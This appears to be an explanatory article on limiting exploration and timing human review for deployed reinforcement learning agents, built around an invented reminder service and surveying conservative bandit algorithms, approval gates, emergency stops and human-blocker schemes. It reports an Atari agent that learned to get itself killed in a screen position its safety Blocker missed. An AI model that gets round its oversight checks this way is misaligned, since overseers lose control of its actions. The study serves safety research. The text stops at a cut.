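# Limits on exploration and the timing of human review for deployed reinforcement learning agents

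## What a learning agent risks by exploring, and what a review can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own choices. At each step the agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which measures how well the action turned out. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time.

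In chess, a move alters every position that follows, so the agent has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. Many services are simpler because the next customer is a different person, unaffected by the agent's last choice. Researchers call this simpler kind of learning problem a bandit. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the special case of reinforcement learning in which the agent looks only one step ahead.

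An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it has to try an action to find out whether it is better than the one the evidence favours. Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn its result, when another action currently looks better. If the chosen action turns out to be worse, the agent loses reward. When its actions affect people, the consequences can go beyond lost reward. Gazi and colleagues point out that exploration can harm or burden people, or drive them to stop using the system. Once someone deletes a health app, the agent can't try a better action with them.

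### The reminder service

Take an invented service that sends people reminders and wants them to reply.

- It sends 1,000 reminders a day.
- The standard message gets a reply half the time, which makes 500 replies on an average day.
- Outcomes arrive a day late, so the agent learns on Tuesday how Monday's reminders did.
- The owner accepts at most 2% fewer replies than the standard message would have brought. That is 10 replies a day.

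The agent receives a reward of 1 for a reply and 0 for no reply. The baseline policy, which has been tested and is already in use, is to always send the standard message. The owner measures the learner's losses against this baseline. Someone then writes a shorter message whose reply rate is unknown.

An agent that never explores sends whichever message has the better record so far. Suppose the short message's true reply rate is 55%, and the agent tries it on ten people. There is about a 26% chance that four or fewer of them reply. If that happens, the agent estimates the rate at 40% or lower, goes back to the standard message and never corrects the estimate, because it collects no more data on the short one. The service then loses 50 replies a day for as long as it runs.

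### Three ways of exploring

Suppose the records now stand at 2,500 replies from 5,000 reminders for the standard message, and 8 replies from 20 for the short one.

The simplest remedy, called epsilon-greedy, is to choose at random a fixed share of the time. The agent picks a message at random for 10% of reminders and sends the one with the better record for the rest. Half of the random picks are the standard message, so about 50 people a day get the short one. That number stays the same however strong the evidence against the short message is. This makes the number of trials easy to predict, but many of the later ones teach the agent nothing.

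An agent can also choose the action whose confidence interval, the range of reply rates compatible with the data, has the highest upper end. An approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of replies among n reminders. The upper end is 51.4% for the standard message and 61.5% for the short one, so the agent sends the short one. The short message has a worse record, but the agent has sent it too few times to show that the message itself is worse. If it had received 80 replies to 200 reminders, its upper end would be 46.8%, and the agent would not choose it. Most versions used in practice slowly widen the interval of a neglected action so that the agent occasionally tries it again.

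In Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each message's possible reply rates. Before each reminder, it draws one rate from each distribution and sends the message with the higher draw. If all rates are treated as equally likely at the start, the distribution after s replies and f silences is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). For the short message this is Beta(9, 13), and the agent sends it about 19% of the time. After 200 reminders and 80 replies, the agent would send it two or three times in a thousand.

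The day's delay matters a good deal here. No outcome arrives while the day's 1,000 reminders go out, so neither the intervals nor the distributions move. If the short message really has a reply rate of 40%, the next day looks like this:

| Method | Short messages sent | Expected loss in replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random share of 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Upper end of the interval | 1,000 | 100 |
| Thompson sampling | about 190 | about 19 |

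The interval method loses ten times what the owner accepts in a single day, even when it works as designed. The fixed share stays under 10 replies only because the short message is not very bad. If that message had a reply rate of 25%, the fixed share would also exceed the limit, with an expected loss of 12.5 replies. None of the three methods includes the owner's limit, so somebody has to impose it from outside. Any of the three can then run within that limit.

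### Regret

Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. For a bandit, the regret after T decisions is the sum, over those decisions, of the best action's average reward minus the average reward of the action taken.

Suppose the agent sends the standard message seven times and the short one three times in ten reminders. If the short message's true rate is 40%, the standard message is the best choice and each short one loses 0.1 of a reply on average, so the regret is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 replies. If the true rate is 60%, the short message is best, and the same ten decisions have a regret of 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 replies, even though the agent has gained 0.3 replies over the baseline policy. The owner's limit of 10 replies a day is measured against the baseline, so an agent can have a high regret and still stay within the limit. Nobody can calculate regret from the daily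 figures, because it depends on the unknown true rates.

A learner may also lose more at first and do better later. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a two-stage supply chain for 500 periods and compared a learning agent with a simple stock-keeping rule. The learner ran up a regret of 3,879 cost units, the rule 1,965. Over the last 80 periods, however, the learner cost 8.00 units a period and the rule 9.84, with the best possible policy at 6.61. At that pace the learner would need about a thousand more periods to make up the difference. Someone reviewing only the running total at period 500 would have dropped what looked by then like the cheaper method. (The final gap is only about two standard errors over 20 runs, so the lead is not certain.)

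These calculations assume stationarity, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of results. Individual results can vary, but the underlying reply rate must stay constant. Under stationarity, 5,000 old reminders are good evidence about tomorrow's, estimates tend to improve as data accumulate, and an agent that has found the better message has little reason to keep exploring. If reply rates change, for instance over a holiday, old data can be misleading.

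### Budget, interval, stopping rule and alarm

A review is a point at which people examine the results and decide whether the agent continues, changes or stops. It can limit how long a mistake lasts, but it can't bring back lost replies. The delay sets a minimum on how long a mistake lasts, because when people stop the agent, up to a day's reminders have already gone out and their results are still unknown.

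"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean any of four settings, and each deals with a different failure.

- The exploration budget is the total expected loss, or the number of exploratory actions, that the agent may use up before a review. It deals with losses that arise while everything works as designed, like the 100 replies in the table.
- The review interval is the time, or the number of decisions, between two planned reviews. It deals with trouble for which nobody wrote a test, such as a message that gets replies because it frightens people.
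- The stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that ends or suspends learning when the data meet it. It deals with wishful or nervous judgement: people may drop a good message after one bad week, or keep a poor one because they wrote it.
- The alarm is a monitor that calls people in before the next planned review. It deals with sudden deterioration, such as a link that breaks the day after everyone has looked.

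One setting does not make up for the lack of another. A budget of 10 replies a day with a yearly review allows a loss of 3,650 replies before anyone asks whether the experiment is worth it. Daily reviews without a budget allow a loss of 100 replies before the first figures come in. If people apply the stopping rule only at monthly reviews, a message that breaks on the second day runs for four weeks. Stopping also requires a fallback, the fixed behaviour to which the system returns when people or a rule suspend the agent. For the reminder service, the standard message is the obvious candidate.

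An alarm can go off when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or stay silent when outcomes have worsened (a missed detection). Both errors are hard to avoid in the reminder service because its daily count is noisy. Even with the standard message alone, daily replies vary around 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, so a drop of 10, which matters to the owner, is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. An alarm set to go off below 490 replies would give a false alarm about one day in four, and on any given day it would still miss a real fall to an average of 490 about half the time. Lowering the threshold to 460 cuts false alarms to about one in 190 days, but the alarm then misses the same fall on 97% of days. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the monitor has to combine results from several days.

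### Agents that learn in use and agents that have stopped learning

Some agents keep updating their policy after release. Others learn beforehand and then run frozen, keeping the same policy until someone releases a new version. A frozen agent that does not explore needs no exploration budget, but reviews and alarms are still useful because its environment can change.

Frozen policies seem to be more common, but the evidence is limited. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write in *Position* that most deployed reinforcement learning systems follow a "train-then-fix" pattern, but they argue against the practice and support the claim with well-known examples rather than a count. Rawat reviewed field applications outside games and robotics and found that they were rare and that few were well documented. Rawat doesn't give an overall share of frozen policies either.

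*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is an in-depth study of 20 deployed agent systems built on language models. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without further training by the team, five used supervised fine-tuning at least some of the time, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. Teams told the researchers that such training takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes. The interviews and survey date from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study did not measure learning after release, but its figures imply that at most one of the 20 systems could have been updating its model by reinforcement learning while in use.

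Some deployed agents do keep learning, mostly where they make many decisions and get feedback quickly. In Rawat's survey, the case closest to the reminder service is Facebook's notification system, in which an agent decides whether to send or drop each candidate notification. Facebook released the policy to a fraction of its traffic, kept some exploration going and retrained daily on the resulting data. The reminder service could hardly update faster than that, given its delay. The ride-hailing firm DiDi continually updates its estimates of what a driver's location is worth. Behdin and colleagues give two more examples, the matching system that Lyft introduced in 2021 and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab. In robotics, *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes robots that periodically receive a policy updated from their own experience and from human interventions. The survey *Physical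 AI* (2026) reports that sixteen robots were involved.

Meta's advertising bidder is an example of a frozen agent. According to Rawat, the company trained it offline and put only the tuned parameters into production. Many teams retrain from time to time, which falls between freezing an agent and letting it learn continuously in deployment. These teams must decide at every release whether to replace the current model, because the new one may not be better. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) starts from this problem.

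A system that is eventually frozen may still have to explore to get its training data, and companies have put figures on what they would tolerate. Rawat reports two cases. YouTube limited randomised recommendations to 5% of traffic when it tested the value of exploratory data, and training on that data raised viewing time by 0.07%. Meta randomly varied its bids on part of its traffic for two weeks, with a standard deviation of 5%. This lowered performance by about half a percent, and the platform would have accepted little more. The reminder owner's 2% limit is loose by comparison, though a missed reply and a misjudged bid are different kinds of loss.

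## Actions that need approval before the agent tries them

A limit on average loss lets an agent lose some replies today and win them back next month. Such a limit works only for losses that later gains can repair. A message might raise the reply rate from 50% to 55% but lead one reader in 10,000 to do something that injures them. If the service sends it to everyone, it gains 50 replies a day, and one reader is injured every ten days on average. The owner's limit of 10 lost replies would not stop the agent from sending the message, because the message increases replies.

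Counting injuries in the reward would help, but not enough. Learning algorithms usually come with a guarantee about the average loss per decision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that this guarantee assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Suppose each of T decisions carries a 1/√T chance of irreparable harm. As T grows from 10,000 to a million, that chance falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the average improves, but the expected number of harmful decisions, √T, rises from 100 to 1,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore use the chance of getting through all the decisions without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each decision. For the message above, that is about 90% after one day and 5% after thirty.

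The choice of comparison can also hide permanent damage. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticise measures that compare the agent with a good policy only from the state the agent has already reached. An agent that has ruined everything then gets a perfect score, because no policy could do better from there. The owner of the reminder service could make the same mistake by tracking only the reply rate. If a message drives away 50 of 1,000 people and the other 950 reply at a rate of 52%, the rate has risen from 50%, but daily replies have fallen from 500 to 494. The owner should therefore keep counting the people who left.

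### The sorting test

Someone can sort an action, before the agent first tries it, by asking three questions.

- Can the service undo the harm? It can go back to the standard message after a missed reply, but it can't reverse an injury.
- What is the worst that a single use could do? The answer should describe the worst plausible case, not the average one.
- How soon would the harm show? At 50 messages a day, harm that takes 30 days to appear will have had 1,500 chances to occur before anyone can react.

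The agent may take an action without approval, within its budget, if the service can undo any harm, the worst possible loss is small compared with the budget, and any harm would show by the next day. An action is forbidden if it could kill or seriously injure someone and nobody could reliably tell beforehand whether it would. Every other action needs approval first, including any action for which nobody knows whether these conditions hold. The exact boundaries are a matter of judgement.

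Approval also requires more than a judgment that an action is probably safe. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026), a paper on formal reasoning, describes a pattern common in fields that work by protocol, in which people may take an irreversible step only after verifying a condition, even if the condition very likely holds and checking takes time. The paper offers no data on how well such protocols work, but its distinction between a plausible assumption and one that justifies action is useful here.

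### A person who blocks and a classifier that takes over

Approving every action by hand takes too much labour when an agent acts many times a minute. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to reduce this labour, a three-step scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning.

1. A person watches the agent and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
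2. The researchers use the record of blocked and unblocked actions to train a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. They set its threshold so that it blocks some harmless actions in order to miss as few harmful ones as possible.
3. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from training, the person leaves and the Blocker takes over permanently.

The researchers tried this on three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so they chose an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. One of them watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked actions. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

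| Game | "Catastrophe" | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defences | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | About 1 per 10,000 frames, against 50 without oversight |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying level 1. An early Blocker prevented this until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

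The researchers also tested an agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, an agent that was still learning attempted the forbidden move about 12 times per 1,000 games. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always choose its top-rated action. They attribute the repeated attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson while it learns new ones. This is a strong reason to keep the block in place permanently for an agent that keeps learning after release.

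The labour needed is the time a person takes per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. It took so little time because the untrained agent often tried the forbidden move. If the agent had already learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 would have shown an attempt, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year for the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent takes far longer to reach all the dangerous places. They concluded that their version would not scale to more complex environments.

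Two other conditions made the games easier than many real tasks. The researchers could slow the game down, and they chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. A reminder service can hold a message until a person has read it, so speed is not a problem, but the reviewer must predict what the recipient will do with the message.

Later work kept the human interventions but changed how agents learn from them. *Parenting* combined blocking with learning from people's preferences and tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several methods from robotics. RLIF treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, so the person's correction need not be close to ideal. HIL-SERL stores corrections both with human demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. These methods generally still need an operator to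 watch and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives a second learning agent the job of deciding when to step in, which correction to make and when to return control, much as the 2017 scheme handed blocking to the Blocker. Unlike the 2017 scheme, where the person left, it keeps a person who can take over if needed.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A person does not need to watch everything if the agent can recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues studied how often the agent would have to ask. In their model, it can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

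Their first result, from 2024, shows that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often will in the worst case almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would have avoided it. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that asks far fewer questions than there are regions therefore has to guess in most of them.

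If the mentor's rule is simple enough to learn, the agent can do better. In the 2025 algorithm, a standard learning method proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the learning method up to date. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

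Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions in T decisions grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. (The 2024 exponent was higher, (4n+1)/(4n+2).) As T grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls towards zero. For a year of the reminder service, or 365,000 reminders, the growth term is as follows.

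| Features per recipient | Questions in a year | Share of reminders | Growth in reminders needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15,000 | 4% | 16-fold |
| 2 | about 43,000 | 12% | 64-fold |
| 10 | about 204,000 | 56% | about 4 million-fold |

These figures leave out a constant factor that depends on the mentor's rule and on how varied the situations are, so they show only how the bound grows. With ten features, the agent would in practice never become independent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is slight when n is large, and they expect starting with existing data to reduce the number of questions considerably.

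The guarantee also depends on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a real service. The main one is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. But two recipients may have the same age, diagnosis and reply history while only one takes a medicine that makes a piece of advice dangerous. Plaut and colleagues answer that a good description of the situation would make these two cases dissimilar. The agent would then need that information and would have to measure similarity without error. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

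The mentor must always be available, follow a fixed rule from a known class and almost never cause a catastrophe, because the guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. The Atari experiment gives some reason for doubt, since the human labels contained mistakes and the Blocker failed on a screen position unlike those it was trained on. Saunders and colleagues had not designed the Blocker to flag unfamiliar screens, however, so this is not a direct test. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues are theoretical, and the later one states that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

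### Emergency stops that reset a run

An emergency stop acts after the agent has entered a state it should avoid. It ends the run, and the agent starts again from the beginning. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used such stops to reduce exploration. They recorded where an expert went and put stops on the states the expert rarely visited. An agent that entered one received no further reward in that run, so it learned to avoid those states and spent its time in the others.

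The drawback is that a useful route may pass through a stopped state. Suppose a run has 100 steps worth at most 1 each, and the expert's chances of visiting the stopped states add up to 1%. The best policy under these stops then earns at most 1 less than the expert on average. In a simulated game on slippery ice, Ainsworth and colleagues put stops on half of the states, and the agent learned much faster with little effect on its final reward. They report roughly tenfold speedups across their experiments, which included two simulated physical tasks.

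As few as ten expert runs were enough in the ice game, but the formal guarantee is much more demanding. On a map of 64 squares, it takes about 1.5 million runs to be 95% sure that errors in the visiting estimates reduce the reward by no more than a tenth of its maximum. The savings have therefore been shown only in a few simulations and may not carry over to other tasks.

Restarting an agent is easy in a simulation, but in the real world it can require human intervention. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists its use of emergency stops as a major limitation because such intervention is expensive when, for example, the agent is somewhere hazardous or remote. Stopping can also be difficult, since a robot that loses power mid-stride may fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) therefore trains one policy for coming to a stop and separately estimates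 whether a safe stop is still possible.

The reminder service can't undo a message's effect on the person who received it. A stop can only cancel messages that have not gone out yet, so it helps to spread them over the day. If the service sends 100 messages an hour for ten hours and someone phones after three hours to report a dangerous error, a stop keeps the faulty message from reaching 700 people. The service then sends those people the standard message.

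### Sorting the service's messages

Here is how the test would sort four things the agent might try.

| Action | Can the service undo the harm? | Worst result of one use | When the harm shows | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter wording of the same request | Yes | One missed reply | Next day | Free within the budget |
| A second reminder on the same day | No, if the person leaves | 26 lost replies a year from someone who gets weekly reminders | Days or weeks | Approval first |
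| "Do not eat before your blood test" | No | Dangerously low blood sugar in someone who takes insulin | Perhaps never in the service's data | Approval first |
| Advice to change or stop a medicine | No | Death or serious injury | Perhaps never in the service's data | Forbidden |

Telling people to fast or to change a medicine could cause serious injury. A clinician can check the fasting instruction beforehand and exclude people who take insulin. But nobody can tell from reading the message whether a recipient should change a medicine, because that depends on their medical history. The number of replies doesn't show whether either message is safe, since worried recipients may well reply more often.

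Each approval should cover one exact text and a stated group of recipients. A computer can check without error whether a text is on the approved list, so the service doesn't have to measure how similar two texts are. A person must review any new wording before the agent may use it. This review takes a few minutes per text if everyone gets one of a few fixed messages. If a language model wrote a separate message for each recipient, reading 1,000 messages a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

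Training a Blocker would take a lot of human time. If one draft in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer reading at the same speed would need 1,000 hours to find 120 harmful examples. The service should therefore use only a fixed list of texts, with a check between the agent and the sending system that blocks any text not on the list, whatever the agent has learned. While a new text waits for approval, recipients get the standard message.

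## Turning a tolerated loss into an exploration budget

The shorter wording in the table above may go out without approval, but only within the exploration budget. Setting that budget requires converting the owner's 2% limit into a number of messages. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this for bandits. Its example is a hypothetical company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time.

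They require the agent to satisfy this constraint after every decision:

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

Here μ(a) is the expected reward of action a, μ₀ is the expected reward of the baseline, t is the number of decisions so far, and α is the share of the baseline's reward the owner is prepared to lose. For the reminder service, μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.02, so the agent's choices must average at least 0.49 expected replies per reminder at every point. The constraint applies to expected replies, so a day with 480 actual replies doesn't break it if the shortfall is due to chance.

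The budget at any moment is the left side minus the right side. Each standard message adds 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01 of a reply to the budget. An untried message might get no reply, which would use up 0.49. The agent therefore has to send 49 standard messages before each untried one, which allows 20 untried messages among 1,000 a day. If all 20 fail, the service loses 10 replies, which is the loss the owner accepts.

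Knowing that the new message's reply rate is at least m allows more trials a day. The number allowed is then 1,000 × αμ₀/(μ₀ − m), or 10/(0.5 − m).

| Lowest possible reply rate | Standard messages before each trial | Trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49 | 20 |
| 30% | 19 | 50 |
| 40% | 9 | 100 |
| 45% | 4 | 200 |
| 49% | 0 | 1,000 |

In every row the worst case costs 10 replies a day. What changes is how much people already know about the message.

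### Conservative UCB, line by line

The agent can also raise the floor itself as results come in. Wu and colleagues built their algorithm, Conservative UCB (upper confidence bound), on the method described earlier, which chooses the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Before each decision, the algorithm goes through four steps.

1. It calculates an interval for each new message, which is the observed reply rate plus or minus √(ψ/n). Here n is the number of trials so far and ψ = 2 ln(Kn³/δ), where K is the number of new messages and δ is the accepted chance that any interval ever misses the true rate. The algorithm replaces a negative lower end with zero. It treats the baseline's rate as known.
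2. It proposes the message with the highest upper end.
3. It calculates a pessimistic budget. It adds up the lower ends for all messages sent so far, adds the lower end for the proposed message, and subtracts (1 − α)tμ₀.
4. If the result is zero or more, it sends the proposed message. Otherwise it sends the standard one.

The third step uses the current lower ends for old messages too, so good results make the earlier trials count for more and free budget for new trials.

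Suppose the short message's true reply rate is 60%, its observed rate stays there, and δ is 5%. The formula for ψ allows for noisier rewards than replies, and for outcomes that are only ever 0 or 1 the intervals can be half as wide. With a day's delay, the first week goes like this:

| Day | Lower end of the interval | Short messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20 |
| 2 | 5% | 24 |
| 3 | 20% | 54 |
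| 4 | 31% | 109 |
| 5 | 39% | 230 |
| 6 | 44% | 636 |
| 7 | 49.4% | 1,000 |

On day 7 the lower end passes 49%, so the short message no longer draws on the budget and everyone can get it. If the short message's true rate were 40%, the algorithm would need about 1,200 trials for the upper end to fall below 50% and for the algorithm to stop proposing the message. The budget would spread these trials over about 25 days, and the service would lose about 120 replies, less than half of the 250 that the owner accepts.

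### What the constraint costs

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at every step and has a regret after n decisions of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is the value of ψ after n trials and grows only logarithmically. Ordinary UCB already has the regret √(nKL), so the constraint adds KL/(αμ₀). For the reminder service, 1/(αμ₀) is 100, and a tolerance of 4% instead of 2% would halve the added part. Four times as many decisions roughly double √(nKL) but barely change what the constraint adds, so the constraint matters less the longer the service runs. A more detailed version of the bound shows that the added regret disappears when the baseline is already the best action.

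An obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to send only standard messages until the budget could cover everything UCB might lose later, and then let UCB run freely. In a one-year plan for the reminder service, with one new message, δ at 5% and constant factors left out, BudgetFirst would wait about 142 days before trying the new message. Its worst-case regret is the ordinary regret multiplied by 1/(αμ₀), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to the ordinary regret.

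Wu and colleagues show that any algorithm that respects the constraint has a regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) for some set of reply rates. No algorithm can therefore avoid the added regret entirely, and Conservative UCB is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. They also simulated a baseline with a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative at 0.6 and three at 0.4. With α at 10%, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

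### Using what the agent knows about each recipient

So far the agent has treated all recipients alike. In a linear contextual bandit, each choice comes with a list of d features, such as the recipient's age, the hour and the wording. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the agent has to learn the weights. One person's reply therefore gives the agent information about similar people and about messages with similar wording.

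*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the constraint to this case. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights compatible with the data and proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then recalculates the whole budget under the least favourable weights, and takes the action only if the budget is still not negative.

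CLUCB provably falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the reward lost to the constraint stops growing. In a simulation with 100 actions, four features per action, and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds. The same method without the constraint broke it in many of those rounds, especially when α was small.

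### Why loose bounds waste the budget

Both algorithms can be far more cautious than the owner asked for. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) showed this by simulating a version of Conservative UCB that used the true reward rates to check the budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, so most of the extra regret in this test came from underestimating the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

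Testing several messages makes the underestimate easy to see. Suppose the service sends each of ten new messages to 20 people and gets 10 replies to each, for a total of 100 replies from 200 trials. Conservative UCB calculates a separate interval for each message. With only 20 trials per message and δ at 5%, the lower end of every interval is zero, so the agent gets no credit for the 100 replies. It needs to send 9,800 standard messages to make up for the trials.

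Garcelon and colleagues start instead from the replies that have arrived. Some of those replies may be due to luck, so the algorithm subtracts an allowance of σ√(2nL) + 2L/3, where n is the total number of trials, σ measures the noise (0.5 for replies) and L = ln(3n²/δ). In the example the allowance is about 48, which leaves 52 replies in the calculation, and 4,600 standard messages are enough. Pooling the replies helps because ten messages are unlikely to have all been lucky. With a single new message there is nothing to pool, so the two calculations give similar results.

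The new algorithm, CUCB2, also changes what happens when the proposed action would exceed the budget. Conservative UCB returns to the baseline. CUCB2 instead takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound among the others that fit the budget, if that bound is above the baseline's reward. The agent then learns from a step it would otherwise have spent on the baseline.

To compare CUCB2 with Conservative UCB, Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten actions each. The true reward rates were random values between 25% and 75%, and the fourth-best action was the baseline. They set α to 5% and δ to 1%, and ran each problem 40 times, with a million decisions per run. They reported results for the problem in which CUCB2 had the smallest advantage, where it cut regret by more than 51%. The pooled calculation alone cut regret by 43%, and the new choice of action alone cut it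 by 12%.

Reporting the least favourable of 70 problems makes the result more convincing than an average would. But the problems were artificial, with ten actions and stable reward rates. A service that tests one message at a time would get little of the larger improvement.

The linear version of the algorithm did well too, though for a different reason. In a simulation with 30 actions and 100 features, regret fell by 38%, and nearly all of this came from the new choice of action. Garcelon and colleagues also used real ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people, from which they drew 100 people at random and treated each as a new user. With α at 1%, the regret was less than half that of CLUCB. (They call the linear version CLUCB2, a name that Kazerouni and colleagues had already given to a different algorithm, for baselines whose reward is unknown.)

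### When actions change later situations

In a bandit, returning to the baseline always refills the budget, but it may not when actions change later situations. Suppose an experiment drives away 50 of the service's 1,000 recipients, so the standard message now brings 475 replies a day. The constraint still requires 490, because 500 would have come in if the service had never run the experiment. Each day of standard messages now takes 15 replies out of the budget instead of adding 10.

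Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) were the first to analyse this case, in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. In deciding what to compare with the baseline, they rejected three candidates.

- The long-run average reward of each policy says little about what the agent earns soon after it starts using that policy in a particular situation.
- The rewards actually received depend on luck, so even the best possible policy could break the constraint.
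- The average over all the ways the learning process might have gone is impossible to estimate well, because the agent goes through it only once.

They chose to compare the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies the agent has used with that of the baseline from the same starting point.

The CUCRL2 algorithm builds a set of environment models that fit the data and finds the policy that does best in the most favourable one. It then estimates what this policy would earn in the least favourable model and subtracts an amount because the agent may start in a bad state. If the budget covers this worst case, the agent follows the new policy for a whole episode. Otherwise, it follows the baseline. Each episode can be at most one step longer than the last, so the algorithm can calculate beforehand how much it is putting at risk.

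Garcelon and colleagues tested this on a simulated warehouse, where a manager decides each month how much stock to order. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 stayed within the constraint at every value of α they tried. The same method without the constraint often violated it in the first 15,000 steps.

The guarantee requires that, under every policy, the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other. This assumption fails when a recipient leaves for good, which is one more reason to require approval for messages that might drive people away. Being careful also takes more baseline steps than in a bandit. Their number may grow with the square root of the running time, though total regret still grows at the same rate as without the constraint.

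The problem becomes much easier if every episode has the same fixed length and starts from the same situation, as when someone puts a robot back at the start line. Each policy then has one expected reward per episode, and the agent can treat policies much as a bandit algorithm treats actions. The number of episodes in which the agent follows the baseline grows only logarithmically.

A full model of the environment is practical only when there are few situations. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids the model by using off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from data collected by other policies. The algorithm gives more weight to old runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The paper proves that the algorithm keeps to the constraint with high probability.

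Daoudi and colleagues also found the theoretical intervals too loose, and so too cautious, in a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, and they limited the intervals' width by hand. The agent still never broke the constraint, but α was 50% in this test, and the proof does not cover intervals narrowed by hand.

They also combined the idea with neural networks, though without a comparable proof. They estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks trained on different parts of the data. On two simulated robots, with α at 20%, the agent stayed within the constraint most of the time, but it needed an extra safety margin because the networks tended to overestimate rewards. The results are averages of only three runs, so they are weak evidence for a deployed system.

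### The trouble with a budget that accumulates

A cumulative constraint lets the agent save budget without limit. Suppose the service sends only standard messages for 100 days, perhaps because nobody has approved a new text. It saves 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 replies. Each failed message uses up 0.49 replies, so the constraint then permits about 2,040 failed messages in a row, which is two full days without a reply.

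With the day's delay, UCB could send a bad message, one that gets no replies, to all 1,000 recipients before dropping it. The service would lose 500 replies in a day, fifty times the owner's limit, and enough budget would remain for a second bad message to cause the same loss.

The more the agent succeeds, the longer the run of failures its saved budget permits. After 100 days with a message that gets 60% replies, the budget would permit nearly 20,000 failures, or about 20 days without replies. The owner could reasonably object that last month's gains don't help with today's empty appointment book.

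There are at least three ways to prevent this.

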